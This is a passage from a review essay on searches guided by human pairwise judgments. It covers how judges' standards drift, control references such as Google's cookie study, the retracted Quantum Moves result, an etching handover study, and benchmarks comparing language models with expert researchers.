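A few runs of the accurate simulation determine a and b. If the expert's knowledge is useless, b should end up close to zero. If the expert has the direction of the effect backwards, b becomes negative, which corrects the error. Using the expert's knowledge reduced the total shortfall from the best design over the whole search by 61%, compared with the same kind of search without it.

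Han and colleagues then combined four descriptions of different quality with four language models. The quality of the description accounted for about 93% of the variation in performance, and the choice of model for about 2%. This suggests that the expertise lay in knowing what the simplified simulation left out, and that any capable reader could use that knowledge to make the comparisons. These percentages depend on the range of descriptions and models tested. The choice of model would have accounted for a larger share if all four descriptions had been good and one of the models had been much weaker.

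### What expertise changes

An expert may recognise a good result when its quality depends on something other people overlook, such as the bond between camphor's oxygen atom and the copper. Experts can still disagree with one another, as the Novartis chemists did.

Expertise also affects when a person stops. A judge can't tell from comparisons alone whether a result is good enough, and needs some idea of what is possible. Novices may be satisfied sooner because they have seen fewer excellent results, or because they notice fewer faults. Ou and colleagues favour the second explanation and suggest that developers treat an experienced user's dissatisfaction as a sign that the system has reached its limits. That seems sensible, although dissatisfaction alone doesn't show whether a better result exists. In the photograph task, experienced participants continued for longer, but the colour measurements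 could not show whether their pictures were better as a result.

Expertise probably matters most for noticing the unexpected. The operator of C-2U saw the plasma's energy briefly rise in some shots, but had to know that it normally fell to realise that this was important. None of the experiments on expertise tested this ability, because the researchers always set the goal in advance and gave nobody a reason to change it. The experiments would have missed experts' advantage here even if it were large. The designers' loss of control in Chan and colleagues' study may matter too. Two of the designers led by the optimizer said that the AI should take responsibility for the outcome. People who feel that way may be less likely to question the goal, though nobody has tested this.

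### Visible and hidden quality

The photograph and summary examples don't show that novices can judge specialist work. Suppose a specialist and a novice compare two computer programs. Program B has a clearer layout, worth 0.5 units of utility, but also a security flaw that lowers its utility by 1 unit, so program A is better by 0.5 overall. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a specialist who sees both differences picks A about 62% of the time, while a novice who sees only the layout picks it about 38% of the time. A majority vote among such novices would be wrong even more often.

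If neither program had a flaw, or both had the same one, the novice and the specialist would choose the same way. A study that used only such pairs would correctly find that expertise made no difference to the choices. Most people can see whether a photograph looks pleasant or a summary is short, so tasks like these contain few hidden differences for an expert to find. We can infer little from a finding of no difference on such tasks about work where hidden differences decide which option is better.

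To test whether novices can judge specialist work, researchers would need to give novices and specialists the same pairs and check their choices against outcomes that neither group knew. The camphor experiment came closest because it had an independent measure of quality that was hard to see, and the non-expert did no better than chance. A much stronger test would repeat it with more people and with molecules whose best placement the experts did not already know.

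## What happens when the judge's standards or the system change during the search?

Most of the methods described so far assume that the judge's latent utility stays the same throughout the search, and that the same settings keep producing the same kind of result. Neither assumption is likely to hold in a search that lasts for days.

Drift can mean at least four things. The apparatus may change, as C-2U did when its electrodes wore down. The judge may tire, or start judging each result against those she has just seen. She may learn something and revise her goal. If a model makes judgments in her place, it may keep applying standards she has given up.

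A worn machine, a tired or anchored judge and an outdated stand-in all introduce errors, but a revised goal is usually not an error. The physicists on C-2U, for example, switched their goal from stability to net heating. Such revisions are one of the main reasons to have a person judge, so a method that suppressed every change in her answers would lose part of what she contributes.

### What pooling does to old votes

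Suppose a judge compares A and B fifteen times. She prefers A in the first ten comparisons, then changes her goal and prefers B in the next five. An algorithm that pools the votes under the Bradley–Terry model looks for the utility gap that makes ten votes for A and five for B most probable. That gap is

u(A) − u(B) = ln(10/5) = ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

The algorithm therefore predicts that she will choose A two times out of three, although she now always chooses B. She would have to choose B six more times before the estimate changed sign.

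One remedy is to give old votes less weight. If each of the ten early votes counts as a quarter of a vote, they add up to 2.5 votes for A. The fitted gap becomes ln(2.5/5) = −ln 2, so B now leads by as much as A did before.

The cost is more noise. A set of weighted votes is about as precise as this number of full votes:

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 7.5² / 5.625 = 10.

If the judge had not changed, the weighting would waste a third of her fifteen votes and make the typical error about 22% larger. Continually discounting old votes also limits how much a search can learn, however long it runs. If every vote loses 10% of its weight each time a new one arrives, the effective number of votes never exceeds 19. That is enough to establish a utility gap of about 0.7 with 95% reliability, but far too few for a gap of 0.1.

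The order of the votes can help to show whether to discount early ones. If the judge's standards were constant and her errors independent, every order of ten votes for A and five for B would be equally likely, and all five votes for B would come last in only one of 3,003 orders. Real votes rarely divide so neatly, and their order doesn't show why they changed. This matters because recent votes are a better guide than early ones if the machine has changed or the judge has revised her goal, but a worse guide if she is tired.

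### Control cookies

One way to detect changed conditions is to keep comparing against a fixed reference. *Bayesian Optimization for a Better Dessert* (Kochanski, Golovin and colleagues, 2017) describes a search for a good chocolate chip cookie at Google, in which a Bayesian optimizer proposed the amounts of sugar, butter, salt and other ingredients. At the Pittsburgh office, volunteers tasted a control cookie and then rated the experimental cookies as better or worse than the control. Anything that affected everybody's appetite that afternoon, such as the weather, would affect how they judged both the control and the experimental cookies, so its effect would roughly cancel out.

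The team first used a packaged cookie as the reference, but the experimental cookies regularly beat it. The team then replaced it with a freshly baked one, which changed what a given rating meant. To make use of the earlier data, the optimizer kept the shape of its old estimates and ignored shifts or stretches in the rating scale. This works if people still rank the recipes in the same order, but not if they now prefer different recipes.

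The tasters' preferences seem to have differed when the search moved to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. For Pittsburgh, the final model recommended 262 grams of sugar and a quarter of a teaspoon of cayenne pepper for each 167 grams of flour, compared with 90 grams of sugar and almost no cayenne for California. Kochanski and colleagues acknowledge that the Pittsburgh data may have helped less than expected. The difference in sugar is less certain than it looks, though, because the best-rated cookie actually baked in Pittsburgh contained only 108 grams.

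It is also unclear why the results differed, because the tasters, the baking and the setting all changed at once. The Californian bakers made about 1,000 cookies per recipe instead of 20, chilled the dough overnight, and left a longer gap between baking and tasting. People picked up the cookies with their lunch and rated them on an absolute scale, because the team found control cookies impractical there.

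While still in Pittsburgh, the team had decided to add new ingredients to the search rather than pin down the best recipe more precisely, since the ideal amount of sugar might depend on how tired and hungry the tasters were. This was sensible, because locating an optimum to within a gram is of little use if it moves by ten grams from day to day.

In California, Google's food service insisted on the right to veto or edit recipes. The chefs made most of their edits early on, and later grew more confident that even the optimizer's unusual suggestions would be acceptable. They had probably learned from seeing odd recipes turn out well, although the suggestions may also have improved. Such trust can turn into inattention. Here the diners' ratings gave some protection, because they didn't depend on the chefs' opinion, and the optimizer recorded each recipe as the chefs had edited it.

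A team that stores its results can check separately whether the apparatus or the judge has changed. It can test the apparatus by running an old setting again and comparing the measurements, and test the judge by showing her an old pair of recorded results again. If she reverses her choice, the reversal may just be noise, since the Novartis chemists reversed about one in five choices when they saw a pair again. But noise alone should cause about as many reversals after an hour as after a week, unless she remembers her earlier answers, whereas a drift in her standards should cause more after a week.

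### Tired and inconsistent judges

In interactive evolutionary computation, a program shows several candidates, the user picks or rates them, and the program combines and mutates the best to produce the next set. User fatigue has long limited this process. Takagi's survey of about 250 papers, *Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (2001), puts the usual maximum at 10 or 20 rounds. One system in the survey shows 20 pictures per round, so a user would see 200 to 400 pictures in total.

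Takagi also reports that people's ratings inevitably fluctuate, but that fluctuations measured in people had little effect on the search when simulated. This is plausible, partly because users cannot distinguish many of the results near the best one, so the search only has to get close to it. Old ratings also have limited influence, since they affect the search only through candidates descended from earlier favourites. But fluctuation around a steady taste is mostly noise, and tolerating it doesn't show that the search can cope with a judge who grows steadily less attentive.

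Another approach is to have experts correct rules instead of making repeated judgments. In Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), *What Should an LLM Know?*, a language model proposed a short list of rules for configuring software, and experts corrected them in 6 to 10 brief emails each. The resulting searches achieved the top statistical rank on seven of eight tasks, but a simple automatic method without any expert also did so on seven of the eight. Correcting the rules took less of the experts' time than labelling examples, but it may not have improved the results much.

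The most detailed evidence of unstable judgments comes from Ou's thesis, *The Intelligence in the Loop* (2023), which includes two studies first published in *The Human in the Infinite Loop* (2022). Users again simplified 3D models. In each round, they rated four versions from 1 (terrible) to 5 (excellent), or gave a 0 to skip a faulty one. Preferential Bayesian optimization turned the ratings into pairwise comparisons and used them to choose the next four versions.

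Two professional artists used the system at work for three months. Of the 134 searches that continued beyond the first round, only 16 (12%) produced a satisfactory model, compared with 97 of 200 searches (49%) in a laboratory study with 20 people, most of whom had no experience of 3D modelling. Ratings mostly moved up and down, although they should rise as a search improves. Ou found a significant rise in the average rating in only four of the 79 laboratory searches that lasted at least four rounds.

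Ou showed the artists some of their own ratings. One artist had given a 4 and a 1 to two identical models in the same round. He explained that his ratings depended on what he had seen before and that he tended to rate one model in each round as terrible. He had also sometimes changed his objective partway through. The other artist had rated a wheel with a faulty back as excellent because he had seen only the front.

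Ou attributes the failed searches to errors like these and to the algorithm's assumption that preferences are stable. This is probably part of the explanation, but the ratings alone are weak evidence for it. An artist who always marks one model down will produce flat ratings even if all four models are improving. His ratings may still rank the four correctly, which is all the algorithm needs. But when two models are equally good, his habit creates a false preference. The system may also have been unable to produce a model good enough for the artists. Ou suggests a follow-up with simulated users. If a simulated judge with fixed preferences also failed to reach a good model in most searches, human inconsistency would not be the main problem.

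In slides for the thesis defence, Ou illustrates declining precision with the remark "I can't see differences anymore". This could be fatigue, but we would expect the same remark near the best setting, where the results really are alike. A break would help to distinguish the two, since a rested judge should see the differences again if there are any. Ou proposes letting users save good results on a timeline and return to them, so that they can compare new results with earlier ones directly instead of from memory.

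### The winner on the screen

Keeping a reference in view can also cause problems. McCourt and Dewancker (2019), in *Sampling Humans for Optimizing Preferences in Coloring Artwork*, asked people to colour an abstract picture by comparing two versions at a time. The current favourite always stayed on the right as a shared reference, much like the control cookie, and users asked why "the winner" never went away. Seeing the same picture every time may bore users or make them judge everything by its style. McCourt and Dewancker consider a tournament instead, which is easy to arrange for a random search but harder for one that adapts to each answer.

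Users also disliked having to make a fixed number of comparisons. Some felt finished partway through, while others wanted to continue after the end. Users did not know what the system could produce, and asked which colours were available. McCourt and Dewancker think this is probably the most serious problem. A user's standard for stopping may change a great deal as she sees more pictures, even if her taste in colours and her choice between any two pictures stay the same. Showing her some varied examples at the start would probably help.

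One user admitted to choosing pictures that would steer the system towards better ones later, rather than the one that looked best. The algorithm treats such a vote as a preference for the picture itself. If the user later starts to choose on looks alone, their taste will appear to drift even though it has not changed. All these remarks come from initial testing, so they show what can go wrong but not how often.

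### Preparing for a new goal

Not specialising too early can prepare a search for a change in the judge's goal. *Complex System Exploration with Interactive Human Guidance* (Morel, Moulin-Frier and Barla, 2025) presents such a search for simulations that generate patterns, for example from two reacting chemicals. The user states a constraint, such as that dark areas should cover 30% to 40% of the image, rather than comparing pairs. The program stores every pattern with its settings and some measured features, and labels it by whether it meets the constraint.

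To choose the next trial, the program picks a random combination of features as a target and finds the stored pattern closest to it. Half the time, chosen at random, it searches all the stored patterns, and otherwise only those that meet the constraint. It then slightly changes the settings that produced the closest pattern and runs the simulation again. About half the trials therefore build on what the user wants now, while the rest keep the collection varied. If she changes the constraint, the program relabels the stored patterns and continues without starting again, and some patterns she had no use for before may now be what she wants.

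In the chemical simulation, 13.7% of trials met the constraint, compared with 5.6% for the same search without special attention to it and 0.7% for random settings. In Lenia, another simulation, the figures were 19.5%, 11.0% and 8.3%. Concentrating on the constraint left the collection almost as varied as it was without one. But Morel and colleagues kept the constraint the same throughout these tests and ran them without live users. The results therefore support the claim that the search maintains variety, but they do not show how much this helps when someone changes their mind.

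The design also requires a goal that a computer can check. The program can relabel an old pattern by measuring its dark area again, but it can't relabel an old vote, because a judge who preferred A under the old goal may not prefer it under the new one. The judge can compare stored results again, which takes some of her time but no new experiments. A varied collection would help here too, because she would have little to choose from if the search had stored only near-copies of the old favourite.

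### Criteria that people discover by grading

People who grade the output of language models also revise their goals as they go. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed nine industry practitioners using EvalGen, a tool that helps people write automatic checks for such output. The practitioners evaluated a language model that extracted the names of entities, such as companies, from tweets. They marked a sample of its outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen selected the checks that agreed best with their marks.

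The practitioners needed criteria to grade outputs, but they worked out many of those criteria by grading, which Shankar and colleagues call "criteria drift". Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two practitioners first rejected any output containing an entity that was not a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns.

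Adding a criterion after discovering a new fault is clearly learning, but relaxing "all" to "most" is harder to classify. The practitioners may have realised that their rule was too strict, or they may have lowered their standards to what the model could manage. To find out, one could show them output from a better model that returned only proper nouns and ask whether "most" would still satisfy them.

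Consistent answers can be misleading too. One practitioner twice marked an output as bad only to match earlier grades, without believing it was bad. An algorithm that checked for drift would not flag either answer. Telling judges to be consistent may therefore hide a change in their goals instead of preventing it.

Shankar and colleagues argue that criteria may never settle, because they depend on the outputs people see, and a new model can always produce new kinds of output. This is plausible, but a short study cannot establish it. The researchers also supplied the task, and the practitioners might have had firmer requirements for their own products. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) nevertheless builds on the same finding. Its tool, Attune, helps users derive criteria by comparing outputs that received the same score with outputs that received different ones, so they don't need criteria at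 the start.

Shankar and colleagues compare their practitioners to teachers who change a marking scheme after reading more of the work and then regrade. Regrading is often better than discounting old votes by age, because some early grades are still right under the new criteria. But it takes more of the judge's time, so a developer with tens of thousands of comparisons could recheck only a sample.

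*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) applies the idea of a control cookie to research proposals. People rated ideas in two waves, and the researchers used control ideas to estimate how far the raters' standards had moved. The researchers then corrected for this change and tested whether ideas from a system tuned to the first wave's ratings were still an improvement. This correction works best if the raters' standards moved equally for all ideas. If raters began to care more about feasibility, and the new ideas were more feasible than the controls, the controls would show only part of the change.

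### A stand-in with old standards

A reward model reflects the standards of the people whose choices it was trained on until someone retrains it. The microscope team handled a similar problem by having an expert correct the stand-in's votes at intervals. A language model used as a judge seems quicker to update, because a developer can describe the new goal in its instructions.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) suggests that this may not be enough. The researchers took 1,000 conversations about health and reversed the meaning of the grading criteria without changing the conversations or answers. The automated verdict reversed as intended in only 16.8% of cases for the model Gemma and 32.2% for LLaMA. These figures may exaggerate the problem, because an answer can fail both a criterion and its opposite. For instance, an answer that never mentions exercise neither recommends it nor advises against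 it. Still, so many verdicts stayed the same that anyone who gives an automated judge a new goal should check that its verdicts have changed accordingly.

Changing an automated judge can also make an unchanged system look better or worse. *Who Drifted* (2026) studies how to tell whether a change in scores comes from the system or from the judge. Its tests deliberately change the judge, either by replacing it with a smaller model or by telling the same model to choose the lower score when unsure between two. A developer unaware of the stricter instruction would see the scores fall and might conclude that the system had become worse. Having the new judge rescore some stored answers would expose the mistake, because those answers have not changed.

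## How do we know the gains came from the human?

Many of the searches described so far ended with a result that people liked or that instruments confirmed, but few included a run without the person. The campaign on C-2U had no such run, and the microscopists judged their chosen spectra by the same criteria that had guided the votes. To find out what a person adds, researchers have to repeat the search with something else in the person's place.

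### What to put in the person's place

The simplest substitute for the human's judgment is a random choice between the results. If the search does just as well, the gains came from the proposals or from whoever selected the settings. Substituting a simple numerical objective, such as the energy in a plasma after two milliseconds, shows whether the physicist's judgment adds anything to the measurements.

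Researchers should also test a well-tuned algorithm that makes its own proposals, because a person may improve a poor search without improving a good one. They should have the person work without the algorithm too, since an experienced engineer might have found the same result by hand.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plasma lasts 10 milliseconds after a search in which a physicist chooses between the shots. It lasts 6 milliseconds if the choices are random, 9 if a computer chooses by energy, 11 with a well-tuned algorithm, and 8 if the physicist adjusts everything by hand. Her choices add 4 milliseconds compared with random ones, but only 1 compared with choosing by energy. The search guided by her choices beats her manual tuning, but a laboratory that only wanted the longest-lived plasma would do better with the tuned algorithm. A study that compared her choices only with random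 choices and manual tuning would not have shown that the algorithm does better or that choosing by energy does nearly as well.

Each version needs control over the same settings and the same budget of experiments, working time and computing, because extra attempts help even without skill. If results scatter around an average in a bell curve, the best of 100 attempts typically lies about 2.5 standard deviations above that average, and the best of 500 about 3.0. Each version also needs several runs, because a single run may be lucky.

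In most of the studies that come closest to such a test, people proposed settings and received a numerical score. These studies therefore test human guidance in general and provide little direct evidence about pairwise judgment. But the same controls apply to tests of pairwise judgment, and one of these studies shows how badly a faulty control can mislead.

### Quantum Moves

In April 2016, *Nature* published a study in which untrained people seemed to beat computers at a problem in quantum physics. A team led by Jacob Sherson, a physicist at Aarhus University in Denmark, had built an online game called Quantum Moves. In its best-known challenge, BringHomeWater, the player sees an atom as liquid in a well. The well is an optical tweezer, a focused laser beam that holds the atom. The player moves a second tweezer to fetch the atom and carry it back to a target area as fast as possible without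 spilling the liquid.

A computer scores each attempt from 0 to 1 on its fidelity, which is how closely the atom's final state matches the intended one. The researchers wanted the shortest transfer with a fidelity of at least 0.999. Fast transfers would be useful for a type of quantum computer that has to move atoms around.

*Getting Humans to do Quantum Optimization* (2015) set out the team's reasons for expecting people to help, a year before *Nature* published the team's results. Algorithms that improve a solution in small steps can miss better ones elsewhere, while algorithms that jump at random can be extremely slow. People might combine the two approaches by behaving rationally most of the time and occasionally making a leap of intuition.

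The results seemed to support this. According to Science News' *Gamers outperform computer at quantum task*, players found strategies that the team's algorithm had missed, and the researchers improved the algorithm's results by feeding it those strategies. The *Nature* paper reported that "players succeed where purely numerical optimization fails". Sherson suggested that the game forced people to form a quantum intuition.

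### A simple algorithm beats the players

Sels (2017), in *Can math beat gamers in Quantum Moves?*, tried one of the simplest methods available. He divided a transfer into short time steps, 40 in one example, and allowed the tweezer 128 positions at each step, which gives about 10⁸⁴ possible transfers. The algorithm starts with a random position at every step. It then picks a step at random, tries all 128 positions there while keeping the other steps fixed, and keeps the position with the highest fidelity. After doing this for every step, it repeats the sweep until a complete sweep changes nothing.

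A sweep requires 40 × 128 = 5,120 evaluations, which take a few seconds on a laptop. Many runs finished after about four sweeps. The most successful numerical method in the *Nature* paper had used about 740 million trials. The published version of Sels's paper, *Stochastic gradient ascent outperforms gamers in the Quantum Moves game* (2018), reports that the simple method found better solutions than any of the players did.

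In the example with 40 steps, Sels started the algorithm from 100 random transfers, and all 100 runs ended with fidelities between 0.531 and 0.536. The fidelities are low because the transfer was very short. If the search does about equally well wherever it starts, a person can hardly improve it by suggesting where to start.

Sels also explained why people had been good at the game. A tweezer of depth A and width σ can pull on the atom with a force of at most A/(σ√e), where e is about 2.718. A simple path that covers a distance L in time T, at rest at both ends, requires an acceleration of up to 6L/T². An atom of mass m therefore stays in the tweezer only if

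6mL/T² < A/(σ√e), so that T > √(6mLσ√e / A).

With the game's values, T has to be more than 0.092 to 0.102 in the game's units of time, depending on the depth of the tweezer. The formula for this limit does not include Planck's constant, which marks quantum effects, so the game was hardly quantum. Apart from a slight blurring of the limit, the problem was the ordinary one of carrying a full glass quickly, and the intuition people get from plenty of everyday practice suited it.

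### The error in the baseline

In *Algorithms Clearly Beat Gamers at Quantum Moves* (2019), Grønlund, a computer scientist at Sherson's university, independently repeated the tests and confirmed Sels's results. He also added two standard methods: gradient ascent, which changes all the positions a little at a time in whatever direction raises the fidelity, and Krotov's method, on which the *Nature* team had based its algorithm. Both started from random values and beat every player by a wide margin.

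The simple algorithm reached a fidelity of 0.999 in a transfer lasting 0.16. The fastest player-based solution in the *Nature* study took 0.20, according to a later paper from Sherson's group, *Remote optimization of an ultra-cold atoms experiment by experts and citizen scientists* (Heck, Vuculescu and colleagues, 2018). Grønlund allowed a slightly deeper tweezer than the *Nature* team had for its algorithms, 160 instead of 150. But the shortest possible time is inversely proportional to the square root of the depth, so the extra depth shortens it by only about 3%.

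The result for Krotov's method was the most informative, because the *Nature* team had used a version of the same method and got far worse results. The team had run its algorithm 2,400 times at six hours per run, for a total of 600 days of computing. Grønlund found it "very puzzling" that the algorithm had done so poorly.

Two of the original researchers, Mølmer and Sherson (2019), at first defended the paper. They replied at the end of October, in *(Of course) algorithms beat gamers at solving quantum control problems*, that they had never expected players to solve the problem accurately by themselves. Their key finding, they wrote, was that an algorithm could start from the players' solutions or use them to simplify the search. This described the method fairly but didn't answer the criticism. To show that players' solutions were good starting points, the team needed a sound algorithm that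 did worse from random ones. Grønlund's algorithms had started from random points and done at least as well as the team's had from the players' best solutions.

In December 2019, Grønlund found the explanation, a mistake in the code of the team's algorithm. Sherson withdrew the defence on 16 December, and *Nature* retracted the paper on 22 July 2020 at the authors' request. ScienceAtHome, the group behind the game, writes in *A mistake in numerical codes causes retraction of our Nature paper* that it had inadvertently compared the players with a "severely handicapped algorithm". It reports that, with the mistake corrected, the algorithm alone did roughly as well as the combination of people and algorithm. Grønlund instead found that standard methods clearly beat the combination, but on either account the human advantage is gone.

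The players' solutions were real, and so was the improvement when the team's algorithm started from them; only the baseline was wrong. The group regrets not running small numerical tests that would have exposed the error, and it now tests its code systematically and compares new algorithms with other groups' results. Researchers who hope to show that people help have little reason to suspect a baseline that does badly, so it would be sensible for someone who expects the algorithm to win to set up the baseline.

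ScienceAtHome gives several reasons why the players' efforts were not wasted. Players had already contributed to research on protein and RNA folding through the games FoldIt and EteRNA, so the open question is which other problems suit this approach. The project also encouraged other groups to build quantum games. Finally, the team learned that its original problem was not computationally hard and that the game had not steered players towards the most difficult parts. In a successor, Quantum Moves 2, players run an optimizer themselves. The group reports that these players appear to match expert-driven optimization, and is cautiously optimistic that their solutions can help algorithms perform better. The first two reasons are fair grounds for trying such games, but they are not evidence that players improved this search. The lesson about difficulty is more useful, since human guidance can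 add little where a simple algorithm already finds nearly the best solution.

### Six hundred players and a cloud of cold atoms

During that dispute, Heck and colleagues let outsiders control a real experiment. The laboratory in Aarhus makes Bose–Einstein condensates, clouds of atoms so cold that most of them share a single quantum state. It holds rubidium atoms in a trap of laser beams and a magnetic field, then gradually weakens the trap so that the hottest atoms escape and the rest cool. The aim was to get as many atoms as possible into the condensate.

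The researchers first tuned four conventional kinds of trap themselves, one setting at a time. The best trap produced about 1.8 million condensed atoms, and the other three produced between 0.5 and 1.1 million. A remote team of theorists then ran an optimization algorithm on the experiment over the internet, adjusting it as they watched the results. After about a hundred iterations, the algorithm had beaten the best conventional trap by more than 20%, reaching about 2.2 million atoms.

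The other outsiders were 600 volunteers who played a game called the Alice Challenge. Three coloured curves on the screen showed how the two laser beams and the magnetic field would change over time. The players bent the curves and submitted them, and the laboratory ran each submission and returned the number of atoms it produced. In the open version, anybody could see all earlier solutions and their scores, and copy and change them. About 500 people submitted 7,577 solutions in a week. The best one produced about 2.8 million atoms, a record for the experiment.

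Heck and colleagues rule out comparing the players' result with the algorithm's, which was 0.6 million atoms lower, because the players had more control. They could shape all three curves from the moment the atoms entered the trap, whereas the algorithm could change only the cooling stage and had to use a single value for the magnetic field. The players used this freedom to make a smoother transition between loading and cooling, which the algorithm could not have tried.

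An average session of the game also brought in about 500 solutions, several times the algorithm's number of iterations, and the organisers restarted the game two or three times a day. But the algorithm started close to the best conventional trap, while each session of the game began with poor solutions of 100,000 to 200,000 atoms. We can't calculate the net effect of these differences. A fair test would give the algorithm the same three curves, starting points and number of attempts.

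The conventional traps were also a weak baseline for both groups. When the researchers changed several settings together, they found a trap slightly better than the one that had seemed best, so tuning one setting at a time had stopped them too early. Stronger algorithms for this kind of experiment already existed. *Fast machine-learning online optimization of ultra-cold-atom experiments* describes one that fits a Gaussian process to the results and found a good way to cool the atoms in a tenth of the iterations an earlier optimizer needed.

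The Alice Challenge also shows how people search when they can see one another's attempts. In a controlled version, teams of five played 13 rounds of about three minutes, and each player submitted one solution per round. Players saw their teammates' solutions and scores but could not communicate in any other way. Heck and colleagues analysed 110 players and found that about 41% of their moves involved copying somebody else's solution. Players close to the team's best score made small changes, while those far behind made large ones. As a result, a team kept exploring even after one member had found a good solution.

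80% of the algorithm's trials came within 20% of its best result so far, while 60% of the players' submissions were further away than that, and many of those were poor. It is unclear whether the extra variety helped, because the game was too short to show what results the teams would eventually have reached.

The group later suggested that players may do well because a game's interface makes an unusual kind of exploration the obvious thing to try. If so, the interface's designers deserve much of the credit, just as the people who grouped C-2U's thousand settings deserve some of the credit for the gains there.

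### When to hand over

*Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023) came much closer to a fair test. The researchers work for Lam Research, which makes chipmaking equipment. One step in making a chip is etching deep, narrow holes with a plasma. Engineers have to find a recipe of pressures, powers, gas flows and temperatures that gives the holes the right shape, and each experiment on a real wafer costs more than a thousand dollars.

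The team built a simulation of this process and turned it into a game. A recipe has 11 settings, and the simulation returns six measurements and a picture of the hole. Each recipe costs $1,000, and each batch costs another $1,000. The winner is whoever meets the target for the least money, so people and algorithms can be compared directly on cost. A random recipe has about a 0.003% chance of success.

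Three senior engineers, three junior engineers and three people without relevant experience played the game. The senior engineers needed about half as much money as the junior ones to make the same progress, and the best of them met the target for $105,000. Three Bayesian optimization algorithms then made 100 attempts each, starting from 32 random recipes. Only 13 of the 300 attempts cost less than the best engineer's. The researchers let one of the other attempts continue, and it met the target at a cost of $739,000.

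But the engineers slowed down near the target, where they had to get all six measurements right at once. Kanarik and colleagues therefore gave the algorithms the best engineer's recipes and results up to one of five points in the search, labelled A to E, and a narrower range for each setting. From then on, the algorithm made every decision. When the best algorithm took over at point C, the median total cost was $52,000, about half what the engineer had spent alone.

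The timing of the handover mattered a great deal. After a handover at point A, only 20% to 43% of attempts beat the engineer, depending on the algorithm, so handing over that early was more likely to raise the cost than to lower it. For all three algorithms, the median cost fell as the handover moved from A to C, then rose towards E.

A little arithmetic explains the V shape. If the engineer spends h before the handover and the algorithm then needs a(h) to finish, then

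total cost = h + a(h).

Another $1,000 of the engineer's experiments is worthwhile only if it cuts the algorithm's costs by more than $1,000. Early on it does, because the experiments keep the algorithm out of hopeless regions. Near the target, the engineer's choices are no better than the algorithm's, so they raise h by more than they lower a(h).

Part of what the engineer contributed was the narrower range. Within it, a random recipe had a 0.27% chance of success, about 90 times the chance in the full range. At $2,000 for a single recipe in its own batch, $105,000 pays for 52 recipes, and

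1 − (1 − 0.0027)⁵² ≈ 13%.

So random guessing inside the expert's range would beat the expert about as often as the best algorithm did in the full range (11% of the time). The estimates for random guessing are rough, because they rest on about seven successes in 2,700 samples in the narrow range and one in 35,000 in the full range. Still, knowing which range to search seems to have helped at least as much as a sophisticated search method. A laboratory would have to choose its range before anyone had met the target, which may be harder.

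The rules put the algorithms at some disadvantage. The algorithms tried one recipe per batch, at $2,000 each, while the engineers averaged four per batch, at $1,250 each. The algorithms also didn't use the pictures and had no chemistry built in. An algorithm that tested recipes in batches or began with a rough physical model might have needed less help. The human benchmark was also demanding, since it was the best single result among nine people, whereas the $52,000 was a median. However, the 100 attempts behind that median all began with the same engineer's data, so they show how much the results varied with the algorithm's luck but not with the engineer's.

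Kanarik and colleagues also found V-shaped costs with other people's data, but the savings depended on which person was paired with which algorithm. The best point to hand over was known only afterwards, and they describe predicting it as an open problem. Costs began to rise at about the stage where the engineers' progress slowed, so that slowdown could signal when to hand over. The engineers may not like handing over, because the algorithms change many settings at once and often try recipes that look like a step backwards.

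This pattern matches the simulations in which an expert's comparisons helped most at the start of a search. It also suggests that the C-2U team might have saved time by handing the search over to a computer once the team had settled on rising energy as its goal.

### Language models against experts

The algorithms in the chip study needed an engineer because they contained no information about plasma etching. A large language model has been trained on much of the published literature, so it may not need the same help. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this in AI research, where the model Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than human experts.

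TasteVal consists of eight open-ended tasks, such as selecting training data or making a model resist harmful prompts. A "researcher", either a person or a model, describes an experiment in words, and a separate coding agent carries it out and reports the results. Every researcher used the same coding agent, so programming skill gave neither people nor models an advantage. Each attempt could use 40 hours on one H100, a processor for AI work, and last at most 120 hours in total.

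Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts with relevant research experience and paid them to read up on their subject for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the benchmark. The model's multiplier is the computing time the expert needs to reach a score divided by the computing time the model needs to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Averaged over tasks, Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

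The comparison was strict on the model in some respects, because the model's figure averages six attempts per task while the experts' is the best of about three. Computing time was equal, but an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including the computing, while an expert's attempt cost $9,123, mostly in salary. For the cost of one expert attempt, a laboratory could run the model 32 times and keep the best result, so a comparison at equal cost would probably favour the model even more.

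The result is also very recent. On four of the tasks, the older model Opus 4.5 had a multiplier of 0.14, which means the experts needed about a seventh of its computing time. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. A finding that people guide a search better than machines may therefore be out of date within a year, at least on tasks like these.

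A person's judgment is easiest to replace when a task has a fast and reliable score, as all eight of these tasks do. Jaffe and Sherburn also tried four of them without telling the model how its work would be scored. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, and the experts never had to work without the score, so people might have lost just as much. But models could plausibly lose some of their advantage in searches where nobody can write down the goal, which are the ones where people usually make the comparisons.

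Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has a benchmark for that situation called TASTE, with 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. A model scores a point when it prefers the same proposal as experienced researchers. Other researchers would agree with those researchers' choices about 77% of the time. The benchmark measures how well a model imitates expert judgment, but it can't show that a model's judgment is better than the experts', because a model that correctly disagreed with them would lose points. To find out who was right, somebody would have to carry out both proposals.

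TasteVal checks choices against outcomes, but it compares people with models and does not test them together. In the chip study, the algorithms did much worse alone than the engineer did, but the engineer did much better with them than without. Experts who now lose to a model could likewise help it. Jaffe and Sherburn noticed that the strongest experts began by measuring how much their results varied from run to run, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another recent model, rarely repeated an experiment to check. An expert who only told the model which improvements were too small to trust might still be useful, though an instruction to repeat its experiments might work just as well. Researchers could test both at the same cost.

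## When does a search exploit its judge's biases?

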